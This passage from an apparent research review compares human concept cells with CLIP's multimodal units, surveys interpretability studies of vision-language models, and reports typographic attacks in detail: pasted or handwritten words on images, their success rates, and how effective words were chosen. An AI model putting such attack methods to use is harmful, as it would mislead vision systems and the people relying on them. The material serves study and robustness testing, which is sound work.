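The two 40% figures, for names and for freshly learned pairings, measure somewhat different things, but together they suggest that we should be careful about interpreting overlap between groups of neurons. After someone learns to associate a person with a landmark, the landmark can for a while activate a good share of that person's neurons, even though it isn't the person's name. Overlap shows that the brain connects two things, but not whether one means the other or they just appeared together. Goh and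 colleagues had a similar worry about CLIP when they preferred to call its units topics.

### What the recordings cannot show

The studies are small, with six to 17 patients each, and all the patients have epilepsy. Quian Quiroga thinks it very unlikely that the disease explains the results, since neurons far from the source of the seizures respond in the same way and epileptic activity should make neurons less selective. That seems right, but the choice of pictures is probably a more serious problem. As Niediek and colleagues point out, a neuron that responded to none of 100 pictures might have responded to the 101st. Researchers also pick pictures they expect to produce a response.

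The recordings mostly concern famous people. Of the 51 invariant units in the 2005 study, 38 responded to individual people and only two responded to a kind of object, in both cases food. The written names were mostly those of particular people and places, whereas CLIP's mistake concerns words for kinds of things, such as "iPod" and "apple". The recordings are therefore good evidence about how the brain connects Halle Berry with her written name, but much weaker evidence about how it connects apples with the word "apple". Newer recordings use more objects. *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features* covers 1,770 neurons in 15 patients, who saw 500 objects in each of two tasks, but these neurons were also in the amygdala and hippocampus.

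That restriction to one part of the brain matters because the medial temporal lobe probably isn't where people work out what they are looking at. Concept cells start to respond about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, which Quian Quiroga considers much too late for sensory processing. People who have lost parts of this region on both sides of the brain generally have no trouble perceiving images. Neurons in the visual areas that feed into the region respond in a graded way, so one can tell from their firing which picture of a person is on the screen.

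These cells do fire according to what the patient decides the picture shows. In the 2014 study *Single-Cell Responses to Face Adaptation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Quian Quiroga and colleagues blended two familiar faces and biased patients towards seeing one or the other. Kubska and Kamiński describe one neuron from the study that normally responded to Whoopi Goldberg. It fired strongly when the patient saw a blend of her and Bob Marley as Goldberg, but not when the patient saw it as Marley. The Sydney Opera House unit fits this pattern because it fired to a temple that the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. So we can infer from the firing what the patient took the picture to be, but very little about how the patient reached that decision.

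A comparison with the apple labeled "iPod" would require showing patients an object with the wrong name attached and recording from the neurons for both the object and the name. None of these teams did that; they showed the names alone on the screen. It's quite possible that a patient's iPod neurons, if there are any, would fire at the sight of the note while the patient reported an apple.

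## Units in CLIP that respond to photographs, drawings and written words

Researchers who study CLIP can read the activity of every unit in the network while they run millions of pictures through it, whereas electrode recordings from the brain are limited to nearby neurons and a hundred or so pictures.

Goh and colleagues examined the image encoders of four versions of CLIP and focused on a mid-sized one, RN50-x4. They studied the last layer before the encoder merges its features into a single embedding. In RN50-x4 this layer has 2,560 units. The image encoder never receives a caption, so a unit that they report as responding to text is responding to a picture of it. They found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of every size. The units also looked much the same in an earlier model OpenAI had trained to write captions instead of matching them to images, so the contrastive objective probably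 isn't what produces them.

### Finding out what a unit responds to

The simplest way to study what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of pictures through the network and look at the ones that make the unit most active, which researchers call dataset examples. If these pictures all show Spider-Man, the unit probably has something to do with Spider-Man. But they will also contain a lot of red and blue, and we can't tell from the examples alone whether the unit responds to the character or the colors.

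Feature visualisation produces a picture instead of searching for one. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activity, changes the pixels in whatever direction raises it, and repeats this many times. The method works badly for units that respond to several kinds of picture, because the program tends to blend them into nonsense or to show only one of them. Goh and colleagues therefore developed a version that they could steer towards a theme, such as faces or text. They collected pictures on the theme and trained a linear probe to tell them from ordinary pictures, using activity in the network's lower layers. Write $g(x)$ for the lower-layer activity that a picture $x$ produces, $f(g(x))$ for the resulting activity of the unit, and $w$ for the weights of the probe. The program then looks for the picture that maximises

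$$
f(g(x)) + w^{T}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)
$$

where $\nabla f$ measures how strongly each lower-layer activity affects the unit, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The second term rewards face-like activity only where it also drives the unit. The result is a picture of the kind of face that excites the unit, or the kind of writing if the theme is text. Of course, there is a face in the picture because the researchers asked for one, so it doesn't show how often the unit responds to faces in ordinary use.

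To test responses to written words, the team rendered English words as black text on a white background, fed the images to the image encoder, and noted which words activated each unit most.

All of these methods show a unit at its most active. To study its other responses, the researchers divided the range between a unit's lowest and highest activity into equal steps and searched a validation set for a fixed number of pictures at each step. For the extreme steps, this meant checking millions of pictures. Someone who did not know how active the unit had been for each picture then sorted the pictures into categories. This shows what share of the pictures at a given level of activity belong to a category, but not what share of the category's pictures reach that level. A unit could fire strongly only for photographs of Donald Trump and still fail to respond to half of them, and those photographs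 would be hard to notice among the many pictures that leave the unit near zero.

### Spider-Man and Donald Trump

OpenAI compared CLIP's Spider-Man unit to the human Halle Berry neuron. The unit responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, comics and drawings of the character, spiders and spider-themed icons, and the written word "spider". It also responds to Peter Parker, his secret identity, and to other heroes and villains from the films and comics. For contrast, Goh and colleagues show a unit from Inception v1, an older image classifier, that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

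The Spider-Man unit seems to satisfy the invariance criterion, but it is less selective than the Berry neuron. It also responds to photographs of spiders, and a garden spider is related to the superhero only by the theme and the word. If this unit stands for a concept, it is something like "spiders and Spider-Man", for which English has no word.

The team looked more closely at the Trump unit, the only unit for a particular person that they found in every version of CLIP. They collected about 650 pictures that made it fire at different strengths and labelled them by hand. More than 90% of the pictures that drove the unit above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. (Values this high would essentially never occur if the unit's activity followed a bell curve, but strong activations are much more common than that in CLIP.) The unit responded to photographs, caricatures and effigies of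 him, and to political messages such as "Make America Great Again" on hats.

The Donald Trump unit also responded, though more weakly, to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. The researchers searched the web for photographs of eleven public figures giving a speech at a microphone, kept those that clearly showed the person's face, and compared the unit's median response to each person. They were struck by how well the responses matched their own sense of how closely people are associated. The test was small, but its result resembles what De Falco and colleagues found in human neurons.

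While labelling, the researchers noticed that pictures related to black and gay rights consistently pushed the unit well below zero, but they had only four such pictures. So they searched for "black rights" and "gay rights", took the top ten images for each without looking at the activations, and found that these reliably produced values of about −3 to −6 standard deviations. I would be careful about reading too much into the negative values, since the network sets them to zero before it passes the unit's activity on.

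Whether a person gets a unit seems to depend partly on chance and partly on how much people discussed them online. The training data dates from 2019, and the team thought 2016 data would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton unit as well. There is no Jennifer Aniston unit, but a unit for *Friends* responds to her. This is arguably closer to the human case than it sounds, since the human "Aniston" neuron also responded to her co-star.

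### How typical these units are

A few striking units could be hand-picked from 2,560, so the team also classified a sample of 50. They judged 38 (76%) interpretable and nine (18%) to have several unrelated meanings, each interpretable. They could not yet interpret the other three (6%). With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% is 64% to 88%.

The researchers could make sense of 76% of the units, but they didn't count how many respond alike to photographs, drawings and written names. CLIP therefore can't be compared on this measure with the recent sleep study, in which roughly a quarter of picture-selective human units also responded to the name. Many of the interpretable units have nothing to do with names. Some respond to art styles, watermarks, or the number of times the same thing appears in a picture.

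The numbers also depend on the researchers' judgement. To estimate how many units respond to a region of the world, they looked at the five words that excited each unit most. For 64 units (2.5%), all five were explicitly geographic. When the researchers also allowed for words that can imply a region, such as "hockey" for Canada and "Volkswagen" for Germany, their estimate rose to about 4% on a conservative definition and as much as 8% on a liberal one.

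The pictures that activate a unit most strongly can also be misleading. The team labelled more than 400 pictures for one of the units that respond to parts of Africa, which responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Its strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are far more common, came mostly from people of African descent. Someone who looked only at the top pictures would think the unit represents a place, but it usually responds to people's appearance.

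The paper notes that CLIP has no dedicated unit for the vast majority of people it can recognise. It represents them with combinations of units, often units for related subjects. Trump's unit, for instance, helps to represent Pence. This is one reason the paper gives for preferring to think of a unit as a topic. Another unit responds to the colour yellow and to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". These are clearly related, but the unit isn't a detector for any one of them.

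### The neighbours of written words

The pictures of words also make it possible to compare how CLIP arranges them. Two pictures of black text on a white background look very similar whatever the text is, so the raw activity is of little use. When the team compared "Terrorism" with "Muslim" in this form, the cosine similarity was about 0.98. They therefore subtracted the average over 10,000 English words:

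$$
v(w) = a(\mathrm{Img}(w)) - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{w'} a(\mathrm{Img}(w'))
$$

where $\mathrm{Img}(w)$ is the picture of the word $w$ and $a$ is the activity it produces in the units. What remains is mostly whatever sets one word apart from the others.

The nearest neighbours of a word under this measure tend to be related in meaning. For "Jesus" they include "Christ", "God", "Bible" and "Gospel". The older text-only embeddings give "God" and "Christ" but also "Satan", "Indra" and "Vishnu", which suggests that they group "Jesus" with divine or mythical figures, while CLIP groups it with things Christians talk about. Subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding "Woman" sometimes gives "Queen". A network would need something like meaning to do this, since nothing in the letters of "King" leads to "Queen".

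Meaning and spelling both help determine which words are close together in CLIP. The arithmetic works only if the researchers first leave out the units that respond to letter patterns. The neighbours of "Xbox" include "Nintendo" and "Playstation" but also "Box" and "Lightbox". The neighbours of "France" include "Paris" but also "Pairs", which is presumably there because it has the same letters as "Paris". By contrast, I expect spelling to play a very small role in a person's judgement of what is similar to France.

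Some associations are offensive. After the average is removed, the similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" is 0.52, the highest the team observed between "Terrorist" and any word that doesn't contain "terror". This association likely comes from what people wrote on the internet, so it shouldn't count as a sign of foreign concepts.

How far the units generalise also depends on which scripts CLIP can read. A unit for positive feelings responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", although OpenAI filtered the training data for English. The researchers could not find any word in a non-Latin script that CLIP connected with its meaning. CLIP does recognise the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese scripts, so a sign in Japanese activates the unit for that region whatever its words mean.

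### Emotions, birds and violins

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has units for them. Goh and colleagues wanted to know how the network matches a picture with a word like "jealous" when it has no unit for jealousy. Ignoring where things are in the picture, they approximated the score of a picture and a text as

$$
\mathrm{score} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\, W\, x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}
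$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the activity of the image units, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the text's embedding and $W$ is a fixed matrix. For a given text, $W x_{\text{text}}$ is then a list of weights, one per image unit, which shows how much each unit raises or lowers the score. The researchers computed these weights for sentences such as "I am feeling jealous" and looked for the few units that best distinguish each emotion from the others.

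"Jealous" was represented as a unit for success plus one for grumpiness, "bored" as relaxation plus grumpiness, and "surprised" as celebration plus shock. "Intimate" was a soft smile plus a heart, minus a unit for sickness. A person might well come up with these combinations. When the team reduced the weights for all the emotion words to two factors, they roughly recovered the two axes that psychologists often use, how pleasant an emotion is and how arousing it is. With seven factors, they recovered almost all of a well-known list of basic emotions, except that affection replaced disgust.

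Other combinations are harder to defend. "Embarrassed" includes a unit for the years 2000 to 2012, "confident" includes one for overweight people, and "pressured" includes one for Asian culture. The method also makes the results look neater than they are, since the researchers removed by hand the units that respond to letter pairs, and they call the approximation "somewhat extreme". To check its predictions, they fed CLIP a blank image for each emotion shown, artificially raised the activity of the top unit, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up.

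To see how the units help with ImageNet, the team trained a linear classifier on them and limited it to about three units per class on average. With 2,560 units and 1,000 classes, that is about 3,000 weights out of a possible 2.56 million. The correct class was among the classifier's top five guesses for 56.4% of pictures, which is low by modern standards but high for so few weights. A bird unit counted as evidence for bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, a string unit for violins, banjos and cellos, and a dog unit for various breeds. These groupings roughly follow WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its classes, though an underwater unit cut across it.

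Goh and colleagues suggest that such a hierarchy may be a universal feature of learning systems, because CLIP was not explicitly trained to learn it. That would support the natural abstraction hypothesis, but the evidence is weak, because captions for pictures of magpies and albatrosses often contain the word "bird". Supporting the claim would require finding the same hierarchy in a network trained on pictures alone.

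### Units joined by spelling

The paper's best evidence for a foreign organisation comes from units that respond to several things. Many networks have units with unrelated meanings, such as one in Inception v1 that responds to both cars and cats' heads, probably because they have more features to represent than units. In CLIP, however, the meanings that share a unit often seem to be linked by similar spelling. One unit responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another to Christmas and "ass", and a third to actors and velociraptors.

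The researchers call these units "conjoined". The words look alike, so pictures of them overlap, and the unit then also responds to the things the words name. The Philippines take their name from a King Philip of Spain, but "actor" and "velociraptor" have little in common beyond some letters. Human concept cells also respond to several things, but apparently because the patient associates them. None of the recording studies reported a neuron that responded to two people because their names looked similar, though it isn't clear that anyone looked for one.

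"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" offers several guesses about why CLIP has units that respond to unrelated things with similarly spelled names. Such a unit might be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet tell the two words apart, or the words might still be hard to distinguish in some cases, such as very large type. Packing such concepts together may also be efficient. The paper doesn't rule out coincidence, and I think this possibility deserves more weight than it usually gets. If 18% of units have several meanings, RN50-x4 has about 460 of them, and somebody who looks through 460 lists of unrelated things will find some whose names share letters. Counting how often this happens for randomly paired words would help to settle the matter, but the paper doesn't include such a count.

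Other units respond to spelling. One detects "-ing", and its response seems to fall roughly with the number of letters one would have to insert, delete or change to turn the string in the picture into "-ing". It responds across font sizes and to rotated text. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) describes CLIP units that respond to any written word, whatever its meaning or colour. These units look less humanlike than the one for Spider-Man, but units that respond to any writing give CLIP at least some of the information it would need to treat the note on the apple as a note.

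### Multimodal units in language models

Later work has mostly moved from CLIP to vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text. Many of them use a CLIP-type encoder for the pictures and pass its output to a language model. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), Schwettmann and colleagues connected a language model trained only on text to an image encoder trained only on pictures, using a single linear layer trained to produce captions. They found units in the language model that respond to particular things in pictures and push the model towards the corresponding words. Changing the activity of these units changed the captions. The language model had learned those units without pictures, so a fairly simple translation was enough to make pictures fit concepts it had learned from text. This is some of the better evidence for the view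 that different learners arrive at similar concepts, although the linear layer did learn from human captions.

Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, developed a way to find such units with less computation and used them to edit the model's text, for example by replacing one word in a caption with another.

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, tried to classify all 352,256 units in the language-model part of LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model. They ran 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions through the model and took the 50 samples that activated each unit most. They counted a sample as multimodal if more than four image patches and more than two pieces of text strongly activated the unit. About 5.5% of units were multimodal in over 80% of their top samples. By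 the same standard, 5.4% responded only to images, 14.2% only to text, and 5.7% to neither, leaving about 69% without a clear type. Multimodal units were more common in the later layers.

One unit responds to doughnuts in the picture and to the word for them in the description, and another to moving zebras and to words such as "walking" and "running". These examples are convincing, but the classification only requires that a unit respond to both the picture and the text, not to the same thing in each. The researchers judged from examples that the two usually match. They also had GPT-4o describe what each unit responds to and tested how well the description predicted the unit's activity. For multimodal units, the average correlation was 0.235, where 1 would be perfect. This is weak, so either the descriptions are poor or most of these units do something that a short description can't capture.

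These units respond to text that reaches the language model directly as typed words, while the Spider-Man unit in CLIP's image encoder responds to a picture of a word. Goh and colleagues thought the image encoder's ability to read was more interesting than a match between CLIP's picture and caption sides, because CLIP is trained to produce that match.

### San Francisco and sparse autoencoders

OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often identify photographs they had taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. They searched hard for a San Francisco unit but found none, and the concept did not seem to break down into units such as "California" and "city". They believe the network's activity encodes the information, perhaps as a direction (a particular pattern across many units) or in some more complicated form.

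So the absence of a unit for a concept is weak evidence that CLIP lacks the concept. Xu and colleagues report a consistent result for LLaVA. When they removed a random 14.6% of the units they had classified, the model's accuracy on 1,000 questions about pictures fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. This is a real loss, but the model kept most of its accuracy.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find directions like the one for San Francisco. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite the activity of the first as a sum of a few items from a very large list. In the version that several of the studies below use, for activity $x$,

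$$
z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{T}(x-b))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}^{T} z + b
$$

The first step scores every item on the list, and TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. The second step rebuilds the original activity $x$ from the remaining items, and training makes the result, $\hat{x}$, as close to $x$ as possible. Each item is called a feature, and since only a few can be active at once, each should ideally stand for one thing.

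Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, applied the method to the embeddings of CLIP and three other models. They used 600,000 embeddings of pictures and captions, and gave each feature a score for how much of its activity came from pictures:

$$
m_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{captions}}[z_i]}
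$$

A feature that is equally active for pictures and captions has a score of 0.5. In all four models, nearly all the activity belonged to features with scores close to 0 or 1, so pictures and captions mostly activated different features. This is surprising because the models were trained to match pictures with captions.

The method seems to be part of the explanation. Picture embeddings and caption embeddings occupy different regions of the space, so one kind can score consistently higher on a feature than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pictures of surfboards score 0.30 on a surfboard direction, captions about surfboards score 0.20, and the cut-off is 0.25. The feature will be active only for pictures, even though captions about surfboards score higher than other captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that many features lie along directions that barely distinguish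 pictures from captions. They also found that features for pictures are linked to groups of features for related captions. The linked features have similar directions and are active on matching picture-caption pairs. So the embedding connects pictures of a thing with descriptions of it, but through separate, neighbouring features rather than a single shared one.

They also checked whether the features come from the model or from chance in training the autoencoder. On one of the four models, SigLIP2, they trained five autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points. The average similarity between matched features was 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 most active features, which account for about 99% of the activity. The most active features represent things such as "red" or "two women", while the unstable ones include features for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. This is a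 problem for finding the counterpart of a concept cell this way, because a feature for one particular person would almost certainly be among the rarely active ones.

### How many features respond to both pictures and text

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that, in the vision-language model LLaVA 1.5, the features active for pictures overlap with those active for text about the same concept, but it gives only examples. Two studies from 2026 give counts, which differ widely.

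*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) examines the first 5,000 of 131,072 features in a later version of LLaVA. For each feature, a larger model described what its top pictures had in common and, separately, what its top texts had in common. A feature counted as multimodal if CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN, both gave the two descriptions a similarity above 0.8. There were 132 multimodal features, compared with 2,291 textual and 470 visual ones. With a threshold of 0.7 the multimodal count is 223, and with 0.9 it is 23. One multimodal feature responds to pictures of kayaking and to words such as "paddle", and another responds to breakfast food. The larger model was also given the matching text when it described the pictures, and the pictures when it described the text, which probably made the two descriptions more alike.

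Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, studied four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Of the features in an ordinary sparse autoencoder that had a clear summary for pictures or text, 66–77% had one for both. A language model judged the two summaries consistent for only 29–33% of these. Multiplying the two shares for each layer shows that about 20–25% of the features with a clear summary respond to pictures and text with a common theme.

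Some features respond to mismatched images and text. One responds to pictures of pugs and to the word "umpire". Another responds to text about Pomeranians and to pictures of city skylines with writing in them. Both come from an autoencoder that the researchers modified to make features more coherent. The modification raised the share of consistent features among the multimodal ones by only one to four percentage points.

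| Study | Model | What counted as responding to both | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | LLaVA 1.5 | Strong activity for both picture and text in over 80% of top samples | 5.5% of units |
| Lanza and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT | Descriptions of top pictures and top texts at least 0.8 similar | 2.6% of features |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL | Summaries of pictures and text that a language model judged consistent | 20–25% of features with a summary |

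The models, layers and definitions all differ, so we can't use the table to judge whether one model has more shared concepts than another. It does suggest that only a minority of features clearly stand for the same thing in pictures and text, at least with these methods. None of the three studies tested pictures of written words separately, so we don't know how many of the shared features would also respond to a handwritten note.

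### Whether the units affect the answers

A unit can respond to something without influencing the network's output about it. Most of the findings above are correlations, and the methods for testing causation are still fairly crude. Lanza and colleagues asked LLaVA for a story about a person while holding one feature at about 20 times its average activity. The story changed, apparently most for multimodal features, but they tried only three features and say they haven't established causation. According to *SAVERA* (2026), Pach and colleagues showed that changing sparse features in the image encoder can affect the attached language model's output. This is stronger evidence that the features matter, but a network's response to a level of activity it would never normally reach may not tell us much about how it normally works.

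Goh and colleagues noticed that a unit in CLIP that responds to piggy banks also responds to "$$$". They predicted that adding dollar signs to an image would make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, and CLIP did classify a dog covered in dollar signs that way. The prediction came from looking at the unit, which counts in favour of studying individual units. But dollar signs change the activity of many units at once, so the result doesn't show that this unit caused the misclassification.

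## Controlled attacks: how often a written word overrides the object

The picture of a dog that CLIP classified as a piggy bank came from a larger test. Goh and colleagues had already fooled CLIP with handwritten labels on household objects, but a handful of photographs can't show how often the trick works. So for *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, they wrote a program that pastes a word onto any picture and ran it on 1,000 ImageNet images held out for testing.

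### The 2021 protocol

The program put the same word in the same eight places on every picture, in one style of lettering. The researchers picked the places arbitrarily and aimed each word at one ImageNet class, for example "shark" at "great white shark". Write $\hat{y}(x)$ for the class that the classifier ranks first for a picture $x$, $x \oplus a$ for the picture with the text $a$ added, and $t$ for the target class. The attack succeeds on a picture if

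$$
\hat{y}(x) \neq t \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{y}(x \oplus a) = t
$$

and the attack success rate is the share of pictures for which this holds. The left-hand condition leaves out pictures that the classifier had already put in the target class. It doesn't require the original answer to be right. The classifier named 74.2% of the untouched pictures correctly, and an attack could succeed on the others too.

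| Text added | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate (linear probe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks had a 97% success rate and changed about 7% of the pixels. One of the paper's examples is a picture of a chihuahua that the network originally classified with low confidence, giving 17.5% to chihuahua and 14.3% to miniature pinscher. With "pizza" written across the picture eight times, the network gave 83.7% to pizza and 1.5% to chihuahua.

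The rates in the table are for linear probes, whereas the apple became an "iPod" in zero-shot classification. Chelsea Voss, who ran the tests for the team, confirmed that the attacks work on both. The probe learns from ImageNet's labelled photographs and uses no captions, so caption wording can't explain why "trash" worked on 954 of 1,000 pictures. The probe had learned which activity in CLIP goes with photographs of waste containers, and the written word produced enough of the same activity to trigger that label.

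However, the probe was probably trained on few pictures whose writing contradicted their label, so it had little chance to learn to discount writing. Its mistakes show that the activity for the word and the activity for the thing overlap, but the activity may still contain information that distinguishes the two.

These rates are also for words the researchers picked because they worked. They found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for units that seemed sensitive to particular text, and "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library" by searching the short ImageNet class names for effective ones. The 97% is therefore close to the best an attacker could do with this layout, and is weak evidence of how often a randomly chosen word would work.

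In the test set for *Less is More* (2023), each ImageNet picture carries the written name of the class that CLIP most often confuses with the true one. If CLIP never confused the true class with another, the researchers used the class whose name had the closest text embedding. This favours the attack, because the object already resembles the wrong answer. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) keeps the 2021 placement but uses zero-shot classification with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. It also reports a "targeted" success rate, which counts only the pictures whose top label is the added word.

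Goh and colleagues were just as strict, which may make some words look weaker than they are. ImageNet has several classes of cat, so if "meow" turned a picture of a bus into a tabby, the attack would count as a failure even though the word had changed the prediction.

Pasted text also covers part of the picture, which could lower any classifier's accuracy. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compares CLIP with standard image classifiers, which were not trained on captions. On versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with misleading text added, every CLIP model lost far more accuracy than the standard models, so covering the object probably explains only a small part of the effect.

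### Words that do not name the class

A sceptic could argue that CLIP doesn't need any concept of pizza to label an image "pizza" in zero-shot classification. It might transcribe the letters in the picture and match them to the same letters in the caption. The written word would then override the object because of its spelling, and we could infer nothing about CLIP's concepts from the attack.

This can't be how "$$$" and "meow" work, because neither appears in the name of its class, "piggy bank" or "Siamese cat". The text must have led to the class through something CLIP associates with both. For the piggy bank, the likely route is the unit that responds to piggy banks and dollar signs, as well as to "price" and "cheap".

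A person can follow this link because dollar signs and piggy banks both relate to money. But such links can be loose. Siamese cats are known for being vocal, but other breeds meow too, and the word "meow" still made CLIP label almost half of the pictures as Siamese cats. This fits Goh and colleagues' view of the units as topics better than the idea that each unit stands for one kind of thing.

Soon afterwards, Noever and Miller Noever (2021) tried many variations of the attack in *Reading Isn't Believing*. They tested single examples, so their results show what can happen but not how often. When they wrote "bee" on a Granny Smith apple, CLIP was more than 98% confident that the picture showed a bee. The word "beetle", which was not among the class names, also made CLIP answer "bee". That answer could reflect meaning, since both are insects, or spelling, since "beetle" begins with "bee".

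Some of their other examples look more like effects of spelling. The word "web" led CLIP to answer "web site", even though the picture contained spider webs. CLIP classified a purse labelled "punching bag" or "sleeping bag" as the object named on the label, but still classified it as a purse when the label was just "bag".

Noever and Miller Noever sum up CLIP's behaviour as "read first, look later", which goes further than their own examples support. When they wrote "bike" in small letters on a Ford Model T, CLIP became less certain but kept its answer, and only larger labels such as "oxcart" changed it. The label "meat loaf" overrode an empty crossword puzzle, but it had to be in large type to do so when other words filled the background. CLIP also still identified a garden spider, at 81%, despite the writing in its web. CLIP's answer seems to depend on both the writing and the rest of the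 picture, with clear, large writing having a strong influence.

In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for misleading text. They took the logos and other graphics from a large collection of captioned web images, extracted the text, and threw out anything that matched a class name. Then they pasted each remaining piece of text onto pictures of other classes and measured how often the model switched its answer to the target class. Ten training pictures per class were enough to find the most effective pieces.

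The winning texts show that spelling and meaning both matter. Some resemble the class name in spelling, such as "senors" for "senior", "J^P^N" for "Japan" and "cRown" for "brown hair". Others are related in meaning, such as "Retirement" for "senior", "katsu" for "Japan" and "DARK" for "brown hair". The nearest neighbours of written words in CLIP showed the same mixture.

Pictures without any text could also mislead the models. Brown logos pushed them towards "brown hair", and red-and-white designs towards "Japan". These pictures were less effective than text, but they show a more general weakness. Anything that often appears with a subject, including its written name, can lead the models to predict that subject.

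In their conference slides, Qraitem and colleagues report that their texts worked better than the class names used in earlier attacks. They chose the best of many candidates, whereas a class name gives the attacker only one attempt, so the result does not show that a misspelling is generally stronger than the word itself. Some of the classes also seem to come in pairs, such as "smiling" and "frowning", and a choice between two answers is easier to change than one among 1,000.

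### SCAM: handwritten notes on 1,162 photographs

Words that nobody selected for their effect give a better idea of how vulnerable CLIP-type encoders usually are. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word or short phrase handwritten on it. Nine people took them with nine different phones, in homes, shops and streets. The collection has 660 objects and 206 attack words, including some that would matter to a self-driving car, such as "no left turn".

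The researchers made two more versions of every photograph. In one, they painted over the writing in the colour of the note. The note still covers the same part of the scene, so any difference in accuracy between this version and the original must come from the writing. In the other, they replaced the handwriting with the same word in a printed font, in the colour of the original ink, to test whether pasted text is a fair substitute for handwriting.

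They then gave each encoder two labels, the object and the attack word, for example "clock" and "taxi". They put each label into 32 caption templates, such as "a bad photo of a {}", averaged the embeddings and checked which label's average was closer to the picture's embedding. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. With two labels, every wrong answer is the attack word, so an encoder with 40% accuracy picks the word over the object in 60% of the photographs.

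Across 99 encoders, handwritten words lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average and printed words by 36, though the drop varied widely between encoders. The 26% cited in *Not What You Asked For* is the handwriting figure, so it is also in percentage points.

| Encoder | Training data | Writing painted over | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, RN50 | OpenAI | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
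| CLIP, ViT-L-14 | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| CLIP, ViT-L-14 | CommonPool | 99.5% | 74.7% | 68.6% |
| CLIP, ViT-g-14 | LAION-2B | 99.1% | 61.9% | 47.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-B-16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| CLIP, ViT-B-32 | LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B-16 | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

"RN" stands for ResNet, the older image encoder design that Goh and colleagues studied. "ViT" stands for vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them together. SigLIP is a later encoder trained to classify each picture-caption pair separately as matching or not, instead of picking the right caption out of a batch.

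OpenAI's encoders did worst at every size. Its ResNets averaged 35.8% on the handwritten notes and its vision transformers 43.6%, so most of them picked the word more often than the object. Among encoders that another researcher trained on one dataset, CLIP-type vision transformers averaged 69.0% and SigLIP-type ones 75.8%. The design therefore makes some difference, but the training data seems to matter more. The same design, ViT-L-14, scored 40.1% when trained on OpenAI's data, 62.5% on LAION-2B and 74.7% on CommonPool.

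Westerhoff and colleagues checked this with ViT-B-16 encoders that one team had trained on ten datasets. Accuracy on the handwritten notes ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. The most accurate encoder was trained only on images whose captions overlapped with ImageNet class names. An encoder trained only on image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had scored highly reached just 71.2%. The researchers suspect that this filtering passed on CLIP's weakness.

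Larger models were not more robust. Models with smaller patches were generally less accurate. In the cleanest comparison, ViT-B-32, which uses 32-pixel patches, scored 74.7%, while ViT-B-16, which uses 16-pixel patches, scored 69.2%. The paper doesn't explain this, but smaller patches may make small letters easier to read. Accuracy also fell as the area of the note increased.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that printed text is a reliable stand-in for handwriting, and print does almost always work where handwriting does. Averaged over the encoders that did well on the clean pictures, 359 handwritten notes succeeded, and 341 of them (95%) also worked in print. But print also worked on 154 photographs where handwriting failed, so it fooled the encoders in about 43% of cases, compared with about 31% for handwriting. Results from pasted text, including those from 2021, therefore probably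 exaggerate the effect of a handwritten note.

### When the right description is on the list

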